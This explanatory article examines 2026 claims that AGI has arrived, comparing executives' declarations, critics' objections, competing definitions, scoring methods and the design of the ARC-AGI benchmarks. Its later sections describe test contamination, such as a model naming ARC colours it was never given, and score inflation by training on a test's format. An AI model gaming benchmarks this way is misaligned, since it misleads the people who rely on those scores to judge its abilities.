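# Has AGI been achieved? How to judge the claim, and how to tell when a system has solved what no human had

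## What is being claimed, and by whom

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system whose range of abilities matches a human's. People who use the term disagree about which abilities count, which humans set the standard and how well the system must perform. In 2026 the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, the president of OpenAI and other prominent figures in the industry declared that AGI exists or that AI has already surpassed it. That year AI systems also began to solve well-known mathematical problems that no person had solved, and some of the declarations are based on those results. Several established AI researchers reject those declarations.

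The term AGI is older than the companies that now argue over it. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, traces it to a small group of researchers who still aimed to build thinking machines in the 1990s, when the field was at a low point. Ben Goertzel, one of the group, recalls that people thought anyone who talked that way was "a nutcase". Musser argues that the meaning has since shifted so much that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

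### The basic terms

The systems in dispute are language models, programs that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, then train further to follow instructions and work through problems. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude matter most here. An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as opening a web page or running code. It picks an action, receives the result, and picks the next one until the task is finished. This requires a harness, the software around a model that passes it inputs, stores its memory and carries out its actions. The same model can do far better in one harness than in another.

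A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. An open problem is a precisely stated question with no known solution, published or privately circulated. Whoever writes a benchmark normally knows the answers in advance, but someone has to check a proposed solution to an open problem from scratch.

Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all intellectual work. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Both AGI and superintelligence require breadth, but superintelligence requires a higher level of ability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that level and breadth are independent, giving the examples of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and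 the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. A system that outdid every living mathematician but could do little else would therefore be neither an AGI nor a superintelligence. Present systems are far above human level in some areas and far below it in others, and much of the dispute is over how to count their weaknesses.

A third word, "singularity", appears in many of the same statements. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* describes it as a threshold beyond which humans can no longer predict or control the course of technology.

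### The claims in order of date

- 2023: Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford University announced in an essay that AGI was already here. Their ground was that the language models of the time could do things for which nobody had directly trained them.
- March 2026: Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said "I think we've achieved AGI" in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. His standard was modest: an AI agent that builds a billion-dollar business, even one that folds soon afterwards.
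- Summer 2026: Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and then Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the singularity had arrived. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had gone only as far as its "foothills" in May, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*
- 3 September 2026: Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed a press briefing on the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.
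- 6 September 2026: Huang wrote "AGI has arrived" on X in a post that congratulated OpenAI on Astra and mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia processors used in its training. The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* gives the text.
- 22 November 2026: Musk wrote that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", as Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* reported. Two days earlier a mathematician at Anthropic had announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture bearing on the distribution of prime numbers.
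- 22 November 2026: Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued from the same proof that superintelligence is arriving. What still keeps AI from outperforming the best humans everywhere, in his view, is "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", a phrase that Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'* quotes.

Huang's two statements are different judgements, not one judgement held with growing confidence. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* shows that Fridman proposed the March definition, though press accounts often credit Huang with it. Fridman asked about an AI system that could do Huang's job, that is, start, grow and run a successful technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang kept the billion-dollar threshold but dropped most of the other conditions. "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever," he replied, and described a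 simple web service that a few billion people use for 50 cents before it goes out of business. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia, his own company, at zero.

Huang offered no definition of AGI in September. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that the post did not mention the billion-dollar company. Between the two declarations, Huang called the AGI milestone senseless on an earnings call but added that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026).

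In the spring, Brockman put himself at "70 to 80% there", as R&D World (2026) reported, and expected AGI within a couple of years in a form that would still be jagged. By September he expected that people looking back would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", perhaps to Astra itself. Altman had been less enthusiastic shortly before. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, quotes him calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and saying that it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least".

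Musk made the largest claim but gave the least information for testing it. In his 22 November reply to a joke about the Riemann hypothesis, he named no model and gave no specific evidence, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) pointed out. Wang argued that the hardest intellectual problems in nearly every other field are easier than the Riemann hypothesis, so a lack of raw intelligence can no longer be holding the systems back.

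Most of these people profit if others believe them. Huang sells the chips, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when Brockman spoke. There is less reason to suspect a financial motive in the November claims, since Musk and Wang were both praising a competitor's work. A financial interest is a reason to look for evidence from someone else, but it doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

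### Those who deny it

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, says he has heard for 25 years that the remaining problems would be solved next year. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives behind the summer's declarations had defined what they meant. He then returned to ten tasks from a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, and judged that current AI could do at most two of them. Marcus made this count himself, before Astra came out. After Huang's September post, he asked whether the Nvidia chief had a financial incentive to declare AGI.

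Replying to Brockman, Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would "eat [his] hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He made this prediction within days of the launch and named no particular failure. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, rejected the claim because she thinks no definition of AGI is stable enough for anyone to measure a system against it. Her objection would apply equally to a confident claim that AGI has not been achieved.

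Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, challenged Musk in a post that NDTV (2026) reproduced. He asked why, if superintelligence is here, there is still no "level-5" self-driving car, one that needs no human driver in any conditions. By comparison, most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training.

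The ARC Prize Foundation, whose test OpenAI had cited as evidence, declined to call Astra AGI. The foundation builds benchmarks meant to measure the gap between current AI and AGI. On the latest, ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, and Brockman announced that the benchmark was "saturated", meaning that it has no room left to show improvement. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the result a major milestone but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When the foundation launched the benchmark, it had said that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI.

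Many of these statements do not contradict one another. An agent could satisfy Huang by building an app that earns a billion dollars and then disappears, and still fail eight of Marcus's ten tasks. LeCun and Wang could both be right about their own examples, since LeCun's come from driving and robotics and Wang's from mathematics. The same list of tasks can also be held to represent different standards. Marcus presents the ten tasks, which he drew up with Brundage, as a test of an AI as good as the best human, while Roytburg presents them as a test of a "well-educated adult".

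### New to the system, new to humanity

Both camps appeal to an AI system doing, or failing to do, something new. The word covers two different things.

A task can be new to a system, meaning it was not in the system's training, even though people can do it. ARC-AGI-3 consists of such tasks. Each is a small turn-based game without instructions, so the player has to find out by trial what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and reports that humans can solve every game.

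A problem can also be new to humanity, meaning that no person had solved it before. The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof on 20 November 2026. Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* that the organisations that maintain the proof-checking language Lean and its shared library declared their "full confidence" in the proof a day later.

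A system can satisfy the second kind of claim, by solving what no human could, without being able to do what any human can, as results from the summer of 2026 show. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture. This old conjecture says that if a network stays connected when any single link is removed, one can always choose closed loops that together run along every link exactly twice. The same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark compares the number of actions a system needs with a human baseline, so a low score means that the model either failed the games or wasted many moves on them.

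The official harness caused part of that failure by discarding the model's private reasoning after every move and dropping the oldest messages once the history grew too long. The model therefore had to work out each game afresh. When OpenAI's staff kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on those games. That closed most of the gap, but a model credited with resolving a famous conjecture was still worse than an ordinary person at unfamiliar puzzles. Astra has since overtaken the human baseline, so the example holds for GPT-5.6 Sol but not for every later system.

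The reverse case is older. The language models of 2023 could do things nobody had directly trained them to do, which is why Agüera y Arcas and Norvig called them general. But according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, no language model resolved even a "somewhat famous" open problem until May 2026, when OpenAI announced a result on Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. For about three years, then, language models had some success with tasks they weren't directly trained to do, but no comparable success with problems no human had solved. Most people, similarly, can learn an unfamiliar game in minutes but will never prove a theorem.

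A system may solve an open problem yet fail at a game with unknown rules, plausibly because an unsolved problem can still be a familiar sort of work. Developers train their models on a vast mathematical literature and many exercises with checkable answers. A model can draw on that training for a new proof, but has much less to draw on for the game. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the skill behind the Riemann proof does not reach far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that a system with that skill might still struggle to plan a wedding. Wang's argument holds only if the skill does reach further. Which of them is right depends on how systems perform outside mathematics, which even a very difficult proof can't show.

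Anyone who wants to judge the claim should choose a definition and a pass mark before looking at any results. The next step is to test the system's range, first on tasks it has never seen and then on paid and everyday work. When someone credits a system with solving an open problem, a judge needs to check whether the problem was open, whether the answer is correct, how much of the work people did, and how many attempts failed and at what cost. Discoveries outside mathematics need the same scrutiny, with experiments in place of proofs. A judge can decide whether the record amounts to general intelligence and, if it falls short, how far away AGI is only after these checks.

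## Choosing a definition and a pass mark before looking at the results

Anyone who calls a system AGI has already chosen which humans to compare it with and on which tasks, often without saying so. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) identifies the access and effort a test allows as another hidden choice. The pass mark can also vary. A system might have to match the human standard on every task, on most tasks, or only on average. These choices can determine the verdict before anyone runs a test.

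The usual definitions of AGI have changed over the years, becoming easier to meet in some ways and harder in others. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* recounts that the term first meant a computer able to do any task a human could, including making coffee or fixing a car. When robotics lagged behind computing, most of the field dropped the physical tasks, which made AGI easier to reach. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the term came to mean what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. The standard for conversation, however, rose. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* reports that for decades people took passing the Turing test, in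 which a machine has to pass as human in typed conversation, as a strong sign of AGI. In 2025, people who chatted for five minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and with another person picked the model as the human more often than not, but the debate about AGI continued.

### What each definition requires

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* separates this into two conditions, that the system be capable across many kinds of work and that it do the work without a person directing every step. To pass, a system would have to beat people at more than half of all paid work, but the charter gives no way to measure that share. Counting occupations, hours or wages could each give a different answer. Construction, nursing and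 cooking are economically valuable too, so a system that works only through a computer might fall short however well it does there. Astra's 59.3% on a benchmark of office tasks doesn't show whether it meets the definition, because the score alone doesn't compare it with people who do such work for a living.

The vagueness mattered while a contract depended on the word. In 2019 OpenAI said that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner, and under their agreement Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once AGI existed. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the wording changed after that. According to documents that the news site The Information described in December 2024, the companies had agreed by 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the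 maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test is easier to apply than the charter's definition, but it measures earnings instead of range of abilities. It could pass a narrow system with a huge market and fail a general one that nobody could sell at a profit.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft added a requirement that an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In February 2026 they said that the definition and the process had not changed. The terms that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April removed the clause and gave Microsoft a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, and these payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) quotes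 a person familiar with Microsoft's position, who said that the company had traded exclusivity for certainty and no longer had to fear the clause.

At the September briefing, a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring AGI. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that he said the term no longer had any link to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a concept for the company's mission and spirit. A year earlier, a declaration could have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology. By September 2026, a declaration had no such effect under the published terms, and OpenAI no longer needed a panel to confirm it.

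Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI without reference to the economy, as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" are at least equal to those of a well-educated adult. Versatility means breadth and proficiency means depth. The standard is what well-educated individuals can commonly do, not their combined knowledge. It excludes physical abilities and the specialised know-how that makes someone employable. A system could therefore pass and still be unable to do many jobs, or fail even though it does many jobs well. The pass mark is 100% across ten groups of tests.

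In 2023, a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris replaced the single threshold with a scale. Their *Levels of AGI* grades performance as No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso or Superhuman, and separately classes each system as narrow or general. An Emerging AGI equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A Competent AGI must perform at least as well as the median skilled adult. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as Emerging. According to Aguilera Briones, they matched most earlier conceptions of AGI to the Competent level, which no public system had reached. Under this scheme, it was accurate to say in 2023 that a form of AGI existed, but not AGI as most people meant it.

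Scientific American points out that Morris and colleagues didn't specify which tasks to use for their ladder, how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one, or how to measure the human skill that systems are compared with. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who study the ethics and governance of AI, object to the division between narrow and general itself, arguing that generality isn't binary. A program that plays every board game is more general than one that plays only chess, and a program that also writes letters is more general still, but no particular addition turns a narrow system into a general one.

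François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that are new to it, rather than how well it performs. Suppose two programs play an unfamiliar game equally well, one after a million practice rounds and the other after twenty. A performance test rates them the same, but by Chollet's measure the program that needed twenty rounds is far more intelligent. His definition has no natural pass mark, so the benchmarks use the results of human testers as one. It also covers only part of what other people mean by AGI. Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 captures "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency" but leaves out many other aspects, and that the "general" in AGI probably means no single test will ever be enough.

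Forecasters need criteria that a stranger can apply years later, so the prediction site Metaculus wrote a checklist for its question about the first general AI system. One system has to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, and solve 90% of a set of interview-style programming problems. It also has to average at least 90% on a broad exam and score at least 75% in every subject. The minimum for each subject stops a system from passing if it is very weak in one of them. A list this specific goes out of date. Language models have since mastered exams of that kind, and the model car, which mostly tests robotics, may now be the hardest item left.

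Some psychologists would not use any of these tests. Alison Gopnik, of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argues that different problems call for different abilities, and that these abilities can conflict. Young children, for instance, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. If she is right, no test can measure general intelligence as a single quantity. Even then, one can still ask whether a single system covers the range of tasks that a single person does.

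### How GPT-5 came to 57%

Hendrycks and colleagues went furthest in turning a definition into a number. They started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into a hierarchy of broad and narrow ones. Psychologists derived it from over a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test results rise and fall together. The team took ten broad abilities, gave each 10 points, and divided those points among narrower skills. General knowledge, for example, gets 2 points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture.

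The tests are not a fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, and anyone can then assess a system by hand or with the best benchmarks of the day. That makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. It also leaves room for two assessors to reach different scores. The team's own results, in points out of 10, were these:

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
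|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Facts and common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving problems without a learned routine | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Continually learning new things | 0 | 0 |
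| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently, without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled in two years, and most of the 30 extra points came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Long-term memory storage stayed at zero. The tests for it include things a new employee does in the first week, such as recalling the gist of a story, remembering a particular event with its time and place, and applying a user's earlier corrections without a reminder.

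Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to weight each ability equally, to favour breadth, and another team could defend different weights. If mathematics counted for 15 points and memory storage for 5, the same GPT-5 model would score 62%. The pass mark may also be stricter than the definition, which describes a well-educated adult. Many such adults have forgotten their calculus or can't keep a beat, so they probably couldn't get a perfect score.

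The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. GPT-5 is more than a year older than the systems in the current dispute, so its score of 57% is a poor guide to them. The exercise remains useful because it identified the gaps, which a later assessor can check one by one.

### How an average hides a zero

A total of this kind can look reassuring when one ability is missing altogether. Take an invented system that scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in memory. Its arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is 90%. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. With scores written as fractions of 1, the product of nine ones and a zero is zero, so the geometric mean is 0%. The harmonic mean, which divides ten by the sum of the reciprocals of the scores, penalises low scores more heavily still. The table keeps nine domains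 at 100% and varies only memory:

| Memory score | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% | 9% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% |

An arithmetic mean lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. That is reasonable for exam subjects but doubtful for abilities that depend on each other. For example, a system that can't retain anything it learns will fail at long jobs however well it reasons.

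*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) applies this criticism to the published scores and calls the arithmetic mean a "fragile indicator of generality". GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70% to 19% under a weighted geometric mean and to 5% under an unweighted one. Its score for auditory processing drops from about 60% to nearly zero, as does its 40% for visual processing. In each case, GPT-5 had scored close to zero on some narrow skill within the domain, and the arithmetic mean had hidden this.

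The geometric mean, however, is too sensitive to scores at or near zero. Applied strictly to the ten totals, it gives both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of 0% because each has a zero for memory storage, so the result shows none of the progress between them. In the invented example, raising memory from 0% to 1% lifts the overall score from 0% to 63%, although nobody would notice the difference in use. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* acknowledges that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

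The choice of mean doesn't matter at a pass mark of 100%, because a system must score 100% in every domain to pass under any of them. Lower overall scores depend on which mean is used, which becomes a problem when people read 57% as "more than halfway to AGI" or decide that 90% is close enough. A judge who accepts less than 100% can avoid this problem by setting a minimum for each domain as well as an overall mark, as Metaculus did, and by publishing the separate scores.

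### Whether "human-level" has a fixed meaning

Most of these definitions measure a system against people. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that people are not a fixed standard, because they differ in ability, culture, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way of combining scores that would make them one. Humans also aren't general in any formal sense. They fail at large sums that a machine does easily, and they find conversation easy largely because they grew up surrounded by it. Majumdar concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison that can't serve as a definition.

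Majumdar instead writes the claim as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where A is the system, T is a family of tasks, μ (mu) is how often each kind of task comes up, Π (pi) is the scoring rule, and B is the system's budget of computing power, memory, practice, time and tools. Generality is the system's average score on tasks drawn in the proportions that μ gives. Majumdar considers a claim that leaves these items out undefined rather than false.

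Whether a system passes can depend on the mixture of tasks. Suppose a system scores 95% on office work and 40% on unfamiliar games, and the pass mark is 80%. It passes with an average of 89.5% if nine tasks in ten are office work and the rest are games, but fails with 67.5% if half are games. The result changes when games make up about 27% of the mixture, so near that point a tiny shift can decide it. Majumdar proves more generally that arbitrarily small changes in the mixture can make a system lose its AGI status when they add tasks on which its performance collapses.

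Majumdar also proves that no computable procedure can certify AGI correctly in every case. The proof uses Rice's theorem, a classical result in computer science that no program can decide questions about the behaviour of all possible programs. This rules out a universal automatic certifier, but not strong evidence about a particular system, which is what engineers seek when they test aircraft software under the same theoretical limit.

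A vague term can have clear cases, which also limits what the argument about the human standard proves. "Tall" has no fixed comparison, and no exact height separates tall people from the rest, yet an adult of 2.10 metres is plainly tall. Under Majumdar's own formula, a system that beats the pass mark on every task in the family would seem to be a clear case of AGI, because its average beats the pass mark in every mixture. A pocket calculator is clearly not AGI, because it fails in any mixture that gives serious weight to something other than sums.

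The systems in dispute in 2026 have uneven abilities and lie between those extremes, so the choice of tasks decides the outcome. IEEE Spectrum recommends that the term AGI should in most cases come with "an asterisk, and a benchmark", which is sound advice for systems like these.

### One claim under several definitions

In June 2026 Aguilera Briones published DAF-AGI, a framework for comparing definitions. It uses five criteria, each with ranked grades, to rate how suitable a definition is for settling a public dispute. An accompanying audit records who wrote the definition, who has an interest in the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can verify it and who may revise it. Aguilera Briones holds that a company's interest in a verdict makes its definition less fit to be a public standard, though not false. OpenAI's old arrangement with Microsoft is an obvious candidate for this audit,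 because OpenAI wrote the charter definition, stood to gain or lose by the verdict, and would declare it. The arrangement had no outside verification until the panel of October 2025, which disappeared with the clause.

Aguilera Briones sorts definitions by what they count as an achievement, then applies this framework to the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim can pass under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on a scheme of capabilities, psychological tests or efficient learning. It can't be settled under economic definitions without evidence that AI is replacing human labour, and people who doubt that AGI is a meaningful category refuse to answer yes or no.

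These verdicts rest on sources from 2024 and 2025, before Astra. The verdict under efficient learning is the most likely to have changed, since the best competition entry of 2025 had reached only 24% on an earlier ARC-AGI test. Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions and assigned the grades alone, and says the framework needs independent users before it can be considered validated. Still, the exercise shows that the same facts can lead to a yes, a no or no answer, depending on the definition.

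This undermines an argument Huxiu makes against the September announcements, that the dispute would have ended if a system had reached AGI. People who measure different things can go on disagreeing however capable the systems become. Aguilera Briones compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, terms such as "art" or "democracy" that both describe a thing and praise it. More evidence alone does not end arguments over such terms, so the continuing dispute over AGI is weak evidence for either side.

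The AGI Society, an association of researchers with its own conference and journal, took a different approach a week after Astra's release. It set the model's results beside the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) begins from the observation that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI" and that neither Huang nor Brockman had named one. The older proposals include:

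- the imitation game, which is Turing's own version of the conversation test
- the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from its design
- psychometric testing, with batteries like those for people
- the Piaget-MacGyver Room, which combines ideas from child psychology with improvised problem-solving
- the coffee test, in which a machine enters a stranger's home and makes coffee
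- the robot student test, in which a machine takes a university course like any other student
- the employment test, in which a machine has to hold ordinary human jobs

The Society lists direct results for Astra on newer benchmarks of mathematics, computer use, office work and unfamiliar games, but none on the seven older tests. For the imitation game and the Lovelace test, its table has only evidence from earlier GPT models, and the coffee test needs a robot. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the Society separates direct evaluations, results from earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable test. It concludes that the published evidence doesn't yet support the claim that Astra is AGI. Diario TI notes that this doesn't mean Astra would fail the tests.

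A definition also has to specify which system is being judged and in what settings. Within days of the September announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It credited the proof to an internal model more capable than Astra; Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. The AGI Society warns against crediting one system with the combined achievements of several. A company whose models can jointly do everything an educated adult can may not have built a single model that can. According to Diario TI, OpenAI also cautions that it ran its evaluations in research environments or through its programming interface, and that results in ChatGPT may differ.

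### Choosing the test late and raising the bar

With so many tests available, someone who waits for the results can usually find one that gives the answer they want. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of passing each of twenty unrelated tests. The chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and an enthusiast can then announce that one. If its chance of passing each test is instead 90%, a sceptic has the same 88% chance of finding at least one that it fails. Walsh's prediction that people would find trivial things that defeat Astra has this weakness, because he set no limit on where they might look.

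The solution is to fix the kind of task and the pass mark in advance, which doesn't require publishing the questions. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a Turing-AGI test in which a judge may design any experience for the machine but doesn't reveal it beforehand, so the developer can't train for it. A human does the same tasks for comparison. Because the judge can choose any task and keep it secret, they could make the tasks harder for a system they dislike. A second person should therefore approve the tasks before the machine sees them.

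Writing criteria down early is necessary but not sufficient. The consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, for example, applies a definition that the firm says it wrote in August 2025, more than a year before Astra. The definition describes AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building software tools. Forrester finds tool-building clearly present, because Astra wrote its own code libraries during the ARC-AGI-3 games. It counts learning as barely present, because what Astra learns disappears when the session ends, and it calls collaboration the "thin leg". The definition set no numerical thresholds, so Forrester still had to decide after the results whether such weak collaboration was enough.

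Forrester accuses other judges of the opposite mistake, moving the bar from AGI towards superintelligence. Its example is Marcus, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard. After Huang's announcement, he pointed instead to the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage, several of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence. The charge is only partly fair. Marcus did not invent the tasks in response to Astra. A forum post by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes him as saying that he made the bet at the end of 2024. He also could not have cited an AGI score for Astra, because Hendrycks and colleagues had not published one. But someone who has endorsed two standards and cites the harder one after a strong result should explain why the easier one no longer applies.

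A judge can check whether a test has become stricter than the definition by asking whether the people named in the definition would pass it. A typical well-educated adult can't match the best novelist, the best programmer and the best mathematician, and none of those three can match the other two. A test that requires one system to match all three is therefore closer to a test for superintelligence, and a system could fail it and still be AGI.

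Forrester's standard for "competent" AGI is too low. Although the firm's general definition describes autonomous action across domains, this stage only requires a system to act effectively within a specific domain and under close supervision. Few people would have called such a system general before the label became valuable.

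## Testing a system on tasks it has never seen

A test provides little evidence of generality if the system has practised for it. A student who has seen the exam paper can get full marks without understanding the subject. Developers train language models on so much text and so many exercises that nearly any published test may be among them. Judging how a system copes with the unfamiliar therefore requires tasks that its training can't have covered.

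A test of unseen tasks needs a new type of task as well as secret questions, and a type of task doesn't stay new for long. A developer who knows the type of question can have a model generate millions of similar ones, solve them, and train on the solutions that a program confirms as correct. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that this can cover a type of puzzle so densely that a model hardly needs to adapt to the hidden ones.

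### How two earlier tests wore out

François Chollet introduced the first test, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, and the best result in the 2024 competition was 53.5%. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the best models scored 3% two months later, a level it treats as noise. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5% on the first test and 90.4% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The second test had remained useful for little more than a year, compared with about five years for the first.

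Better reasoning explains part of the rise, but ARC Prize believes that training on the format explains part of it too. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the grids as plain numbers, without naming the test or saying which colour each number stood for. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses. This strongly suggests that the model's training data included ARC-AGI puzzles, though not necessarily the hidden ones.

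### Games without instructions

For ARC-AGI-3 the foundation replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply. The first level is easy so that the player can discover the basics, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

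The designers allowed only basic notions any player should have, such as the idea that objects persist and collide. They banned letters, numbers and conventions like green for "go". They checked that two games differed by looking for a single program that could solve both. If that program was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. They also ran random moves, up to a million at a time, to make sure nobody could get past the later levels by luck.

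Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. It keeps the last 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones, and the designers gave them different mechanics. Outside researchers can generally use only the public games, as *Schema* (2026) does, so their scores aren't comparable with the official ones. To show how little a score on the public games can mean, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

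### What "humans can solve every game" means

To find games that people could solve, ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco. Each person had one attempt per game. The foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two people, usually out of about ten, finished all its levels. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

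ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten players finished one of the public games, but only two of fourteen finished another. The published counts total 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%, and these are the easier games. That rate is hard to reconcile with Alberto's statement in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans "reliably score >90%".

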